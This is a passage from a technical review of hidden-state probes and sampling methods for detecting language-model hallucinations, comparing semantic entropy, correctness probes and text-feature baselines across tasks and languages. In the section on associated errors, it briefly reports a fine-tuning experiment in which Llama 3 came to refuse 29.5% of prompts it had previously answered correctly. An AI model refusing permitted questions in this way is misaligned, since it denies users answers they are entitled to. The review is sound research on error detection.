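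The probe with LoRA still caught only 72% of invented entities when it flagged 10% of the genuine ones. In a test on SimpleQA, reducing errors by a useful amount also removed about half of the correct answers. The method is also worse at handling false relations between real things. For example, "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real institution and a real year, but can still be false of the person described.

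Probes trained on one model also detected invented entities in other models' answers, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's answers. In that test, the probe's own model reads text that another model wrote, so the probe can't depend on the generating model's internal uncertainty. It probably responds to whether a statement fits what its own model has learned. That is useful for catching errors but is weak evidence that a post-trained model tracks its own uncertainty.

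*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural networks detect hallucinations at the token level better than linear probes do. In tests on shorter answers, Srey and colleagues found that neural networks add little when the input is already a strong hidden-state feature.

### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy detects errors only if the wrong answers vary, and post-training can remove that variation. Suppose a base model is asked which city hosted the 1904 Olympics, and it answers St. Louis with probability 0.6, Chicago with 0.2, and Paris and London with 0.1 each. If tuning multiplies the log-probabilities by 2.5, the temperature Kadavath and colleagues needed to correct Anthropic's assistant, the probabilities become 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01 after normalization. The chance that ten samples all name St.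 Louis rises from 0.6% to 43%, although the model has learned nothing new about the Olympics. If Chicago had been the most likely answer instead, all ten samples would often give the same wrong answer, and the entropy would be 0.

Sampling at a higher temperature would undo a pure sharpening like this one, but it would not help if tuning had moved nearly all the probability onto one wrong answer.

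Huang and colleagues found that semantic entropy loses most of its value after tuning. They report that 68% of near-certain errors repeat on every resampling. At that rate, the post-trained Mistral-7B would make about 930 such repeating errors, or 7% of its roughly 13,000 errors. Less confident errors can repeat too, so the full share of repeating errors is probably higher.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well different scores separate self-consistent errors from right answers. They called an error self-consistent if fifteen further samples all had the same meaning as the original answer. Across several sizes of post-trained Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two question sets, with each probe trained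 and tested on the same question set.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Correctness probe | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.75 to 0.86 |
| Correctness probe plus a second model | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost by definition. The researchers selected errors whose samples all agree, while some right answers vary across samples, so the errors can look more certain than the right answers. The correctness probe's result is more informative because the selection doesn't guarantee that the probe will work. The probe does worse on repeated errors than on varying ones, but it stays well above chance.

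The sampling temperature affects how many errors count as repeated. Tan, Sun and colleagues sampled at 0.5 and Huang and colleagues at 0.7, and both settings sharpen the model's probabilities. Kossen and colleagues used 1, where some errors that repeat at lower temperatures would probably vary between samples. None of these papers compares how often base and post-trained models repeat their errors at a matched level of confidence.

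A probe trained to predict semantic entropy should miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses. When the model always repeats a wrong answer, the training target is low entropy, just as it is for a fact the model has learned well. A correctness probe gets the label "wrong" for that answer, so it can learn whatever distinguishes the two cases. This argument is sound but untested, because Kossen and colleagues didn't evaluate their probes on repeated errors separately. An imperfect entropy probe could even do slightly better than semantic entropy itself, if the hidden states for some repeated errors resemble those for uncertain answers. Correctness labels don't remove the problem either, since Xi and colleagues' correctness probe also missed firm misconceptions.

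The last row of the table adds a probe on a second model, which reads the first model's answer. Models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. When Qwen2.5-72B read Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the best combination did not use the smaller model's hidden states. The larger model seems to help because it has learned more facts, and its probe gives little insight into the smaller model's uncertainty.

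Misleading text in the prompt can also make a model confidently wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) report that a probe improves detection of unreliable answers in such cases. The probe combines the hidden states of tokens selected by their output uncertainty.

### Costs and blind spots compared

The table counts work beyond writing the answer itself.

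| Method | Extra work per question | Training data | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | None | Confident errors |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers, plus grouping | None | Errors the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy probe | One weighted sum | About 2,000 questions with ten samples each, no correctness labels | Probably the same errors, and it is less accurate than sampling |
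| Correctness probe | One weighted sum | A few hundred graded answers or more | Some repeated errors, unfamiliar tasks |
| Trajectory features | A few hundred simple calculations | About 8,000 graded questions per dataset | Anything but multiple choice, so far |
| Token-level probe | One weighted sum per token | 2,000 or more long answers, checked by web search | False relations between real entities |
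| Correctness probe plus a second model | One reading of the answer by another model | Graded answers | Errors both models share |

A correctness probe needs relatively few labels on familiar questions. For Qwen3-8B, Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 graded answers were enough for useful performance and that further labels brought modest gains. Long answers take more work to label because someone has to check every claim.

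They also compared probes with sampling when the target task had no labels. They trained probes on seven sets of short questions and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The probes used one answer per question, while semantic entropy used five samples. For Qwen3-8B, the probes were among the best methods. For Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, methods that need no training were often as good or better. Several combinations of probe and subject performed close to chance.

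## When correctness probes mislead

A correctness probe can do well on questions like those it was trained on for reasons unrelated to how the model represents its own errors. It may respond to the topic, the implausibility of a wrong answer, or the length of the response.

### A separate direction for each task

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression as a correctness probe on each of seven question sets and tested it on the other six. Their main model was the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B, and the probes read the last layer's hidden state at the token that ends the response. Probes transferred well among three sets that test general factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but there was little transfer to or from a biology set and two mathematics sets.

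Probes with more similar weights transferred better between datasets (correlation 0.59). The cosine similarity between probe weights was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets. Weights with a cosine of 0.4 are still far more alike than random directions, so Azizian and colleagues overstate the difference when they call a cosine below 0.5 nearly orthogonal.

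More varied training data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six sets lost much of their performance on the seventh. The researchers then used labelled answers from the seventh set to find the best weighted combination of the other six probes:

$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight vector of probe $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is its share of the combination. Even this combination did worse than a probe trained on the seventh set, so that set's direction is not simply a mixture of the others.

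However, a single probe trained on all seven sets did almost as well as the seven separate ones, and so did the plain sum of the seven weight vectors. The success of the sum only rules out directions that oppose each other, because vectors that point the same way don't interfere when added. Azizian and colleagues take it as further evidence of orthogonality, on the grounds that overlapping directions would interfere. A high score on a mixed test is also weak evidence of a general signal of doubt, because one probe can combine several task-specific rules.

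Probes sometimes do transfer. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe still ranked answers to mathematics problems well. A probe that transfers poorly may still have found something real, because failing to recall a name and making a slip in algebra are different events, and there is no reason to expect them to leave the same trace in the hidden states.

### False statements that are easy to spot

Azaria and Mitchell's probe may have learned to recognize the unlikely sentences that random substitution produces. Servedio and colleagues tested this with sentences matched on perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text of $n$ tokens is to a model:

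$$\mathrm{PP}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to token $i$. For each true statement, they tried every alternative value in the dataset and computed the perplexity of the resulting sentences. They kept a fact only if the true version's perplexity was in the lowest 10%, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They then drew the false version from the alternatives whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one.

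They also built a set from the models' own answers. Each model answered every TriviaQA question ten times, GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and the researchers kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. The table gives the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier at the better middle layer for each model. The first three rows are averages over the same five topics.

| Training and test statements | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
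|---|---|---|
| Random substitutions for both | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Random substitutions, tested on matched perplexity | 74.5% | 64.8% |
| Matched perplexity for both | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| The model's own trivia answers for both | 59.4% | 58.3% |

Probe accuracy fell 7 to 9 points when the sentences were matched for perplexity, so the probes' original accuracy came partly from detecting implausible sentences. The remaining accuracy is harder to explain this way, because many false sentences in the matched set had lower perplexity than the true ones, and a classifier that flagged unlikely sentences would do badly on them. The drop varied by topic. For Llama 2, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.4% on cities and from 78.8% to 58.4% on animals, although the matched animal set has only 116 sentences.

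Servedio and colleagues conclude from the last row that the probes don't generalize well to statements written by a model. But their trivia set changes two things at once. The model writes the statements, and about half of its answers to every question are right, so a probe can't score better by recognizing hard questions. Xi and colleagues' much stronger probe also did poorly at separating right and wrong answers to the same question. The classifier may also contribute to the low score, because it is an untuned neural network that uses the last token of the statement, and Orgad and colleagues found much more information at the exact answer. The 59% therefore probably underestimates what the hidden states contain.

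### Recall that looks like knowledge

A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training text. The same association produces the right answer when the question is where he studied. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true.

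They gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual prompts built from Wikidata, and it completed 3,506 correctly. For each error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They called the error associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. They then trained and tested separate probes on each kind, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

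| Score | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Much of the probe's 0.93 on unassociated errors could come from recognizing obscure subjects, since page views, which come from outside the model, reach 0.87. Associated errors are more common when the subject is well known. Among the most viewed subjects, they make up 14% of all answers and 29% of the errors.

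Scores on associated errors are low partly because Cheang and colleagues selected errors that depend on the subject more than a typical right answer does, which makes the errors resemble right answers. The probe's 0.69 is still well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about truth as well as recall.

An overall score would hide this weakness. Associated errors are 16% of all errors here, so a probe that matched both last-token results would have an AUROC of about 0.89 with the two kinds of error in their natural proportions ($0.16\times0.69+0.84\times0.93$). The problem also affects training. When Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind but only 28% of prompts that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously completed correctly.

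### Rivals that never see the hidden states

Ten visible features of the answer beat a probe on the logic task described earlier. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, made similar comparisons on hard mathematics problems, using the reasoning models Qwen3 4B and 8B. They trained a probe on the hidden states of the whole solution and a classifier on eleven features of its text, such as how often the model backtracked, to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for the text features. Both gains were below 0.05, the minimum they had set in advance for counting a gain as evidence that a probe uses the hidden states. However, adding the probe's score to the text features did improve the predictions.

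They also tried to find the step at which a solution went wrong. From points along each wrong solution, they sampled fresh continuations and recorded the share $V_t$ that reached the right answer. The failing step is the first one after which that share never rises above 10%:

$$t_{\text{fail}}=\min\Bigl\{t:\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}\le0.1\Bigr\}$$

The failing step tends to come late in a solution, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. A length rule can therefore guess the failing step by picking the one at a fixed fraction of the solution, such as 0.75. Subhnil and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps of the failing one. A probe trained to find the failing step didn't beat the length rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 solutions from the 4B model. A different probe, tested on the 8B model, also did worse than the rule.

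The hidden states may still contain information about the failing step. The 4B probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the solutions, and when they did, they were right about equally often. The probe beat the rule under one of two training settings when its predictions were averaged over five runs. The labels are noisy because they rest on only 4 to 16 continuations at each point.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ask how much hidden states add to an error detector that already uses the text of the question and answer, surface features, token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They tested post-trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks: recalling standard identifiers for attacks and weaknesses, and answering multiple-choice questions.

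| Model and task | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, hidden states alone | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

On the identifier task, a probe with an AUROC of 0.944 adds less than 0.002 to the baseline's AUROC. Li and colleagues conclude that a high score for hidden states alone is a poor guide to how much they add to a baseline. The gains are small partly because the baseline leaves little room for improvement. In all four rows, adding hidden states reduces the number of wrongly ordered pairs by 14% to 17%. On multiple choice, hidden states alone do slightly better than the baseline, which needs several sampled answers per question. A probe may be redundant for a system that already samples, but a good replacement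 where sampling is impractical.

### Control tasks, and information the model may not use

A probe with thousands of weights can also memorize. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. The researcher gives each item a random label, keeps that label wherever the item appears, and fits the same kind of probe to the same hidden states. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorizing each item's label. If a probe reaches 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on the control task, memorization could account for most of the 90%.

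In Li and colleagues' identifier task, the same identifiers can appear in the training and test data, and a classifier that used only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. A control that randomly relabels each identifier as real or invented would show how much of that performance a probe could get by memorizing labels. This control is less useful when every test question is new, because memorized labels then don't help.

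Even a probe that passes a control task may use information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, such as question length in the earlier example. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on hidden states from the same layers of Qwen3 8B. The first learned from final answers and the second from the success rates of sampled continuations. They then paired solutions ruined by a single step with ones that could still have succeeded. The first probe scored the ruined solution higher in 76% of pairs, and the second did so in 40%. These opposite rankings can't both be the model's own confidence, and we can't tell from the probes' scores whether either one is.

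Testing whether a model uses the signal a probe detects requires an intervention, like the steering experiments on abstention, and it must measure a behaviour that the signal could plausibly affect. Subhnil and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues that decoded correctness from every model it tested, but found that steering two of them along the probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the signal, because a signal of doubt can't supply a missing fact. Abstention would have been a better measure.

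### What carries over to new data

Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of probe input on five models and seven question sets, keeping everything else the same. On familiar questions, raw hidden states and attention patterns were hard to beat. Their advantage narrowed considerably on other question sets, especially ones with a different answer format, where compact summaries kept more of their performance. One such summary measures how much the layers disagree in direction:

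$$1-\Bigl\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert\bar h_l\rVert}\Bigr\rVert$$

Here $\bar h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, averaged over the answer's tokens, and $L$ is the number of layers. The value is 0 if the hidden states at all layers point the same way and approaches 1 if they cancel out. The researchers combined it with another measure of spread across layers and the entropy of the output. A probe with only three inputs can learn little that is specific to one dataset. The list of the ten highest token probabilities, which comes entirely from the output, also transferred well. This agrees with Orgad and colleagues' finding that transferred probes rarely beat the best output score.

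Asking for a one-sentence explanation also generally made right and wrong answers harder to separate than asking for the answer alone, although the models were no less accurate. Longer reasoning partly restored the separation. Each test set had only about 200 answers, so small differences between inputs are unreliable.

The best evidence for a more general signal comes from transfer between languages. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe on French answers and applied it to five other languages without refitting. The probe is a logistic regression on a learned weighted average of the hidden states at all layers. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions translated into many languages, using hidden states from the last token of the answer.

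| Test language | Model's accuracy | AUROC, probe trained on French | AUROC, probe trained on the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 18% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| English | 26% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Polish | 16% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 13% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Japanese | 12% | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The French probe worked almost as well on Spanish and Russian as probes trained on those languages. It lost the most on Japanese, where a probe trained on Japanese answers did best of all, so the hidden states do contain the information, but in a different direction from the French one. Kyriakou and colleagues find that transfer broadly weakens with linguistic distance, though the French probe scored lower on English than on Russian. When they removed layers from the average, the middle ones mattered most.

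### Four checks on one published probe

The French probe is a good one to check, because the paper reports more than most do about its labels and baselines.

The probe does not consistently rank answers better than the model's own token probabilities do. On MKQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.82 for Spanish, 0.80 for Russian and 0.64 for Japanese, compared with 0.81, 0.79 and 0.81 for the token probabilities. On MMLU exam questions asked without options, the probe did better on Spanish (0.74 against 0.70) but worse on Russian and Japanese. The comparison also lacks a classifier that sees only the question, which matters because the questions are the same in every language, and one about an obscure person is probably hard in all of them.

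GPT-4.1 models graded the answers, and two native speakers of each language checked a sample of 50. The grades matched theirs in 90.3% of cases. Agreement was weakest for Japanese, where nearly all the grader's mistakes were right answers marked wrong. These mistakes can't explain the low Japanese AUROC. Even if the grader had rejected a quarter of the right answers, those answers would make up less than 5% of the ones labelled wrong and lower the AUROC by only about 0.01.

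The researchers held out languages, but they tested each probe on translations of the dataset it was trained on. The results therefore show that the signal survives a change of language, but not whether it survives a change from trivia to exam questions or mathematics. Results from Azizian and colleagues suggest that mathematics would be the harder of the two changes.

**Class balance.** Qwen3 gets only 12% to 26% of the MKQA questions right, so probe accuracy would be as hard to interpret here as in Yao and colleagues' table. Kyriakou and colleagues sensibly report AUROC instead. ECE is also misleading on such data, because a constant confidence of 0 has an ECE equal to the model's accuracy. That accuracy is 0.13 for Russian and 0.12 for Japanese, while the French probe's ECE is 0.16 for both. The probe has a higher ECE than the constant in four of the five new languages.

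Differences in the model's accuracy between languages can't fully explain the change in calibration, though Kyriakou and colleagues attribute much of it to them. On the exam questions, accuracy falls only from 27% in French to 22% in Russian, while ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.42. The Russian hidden states must shift the probe's output toward higher confidence, whether or not the answers are right.
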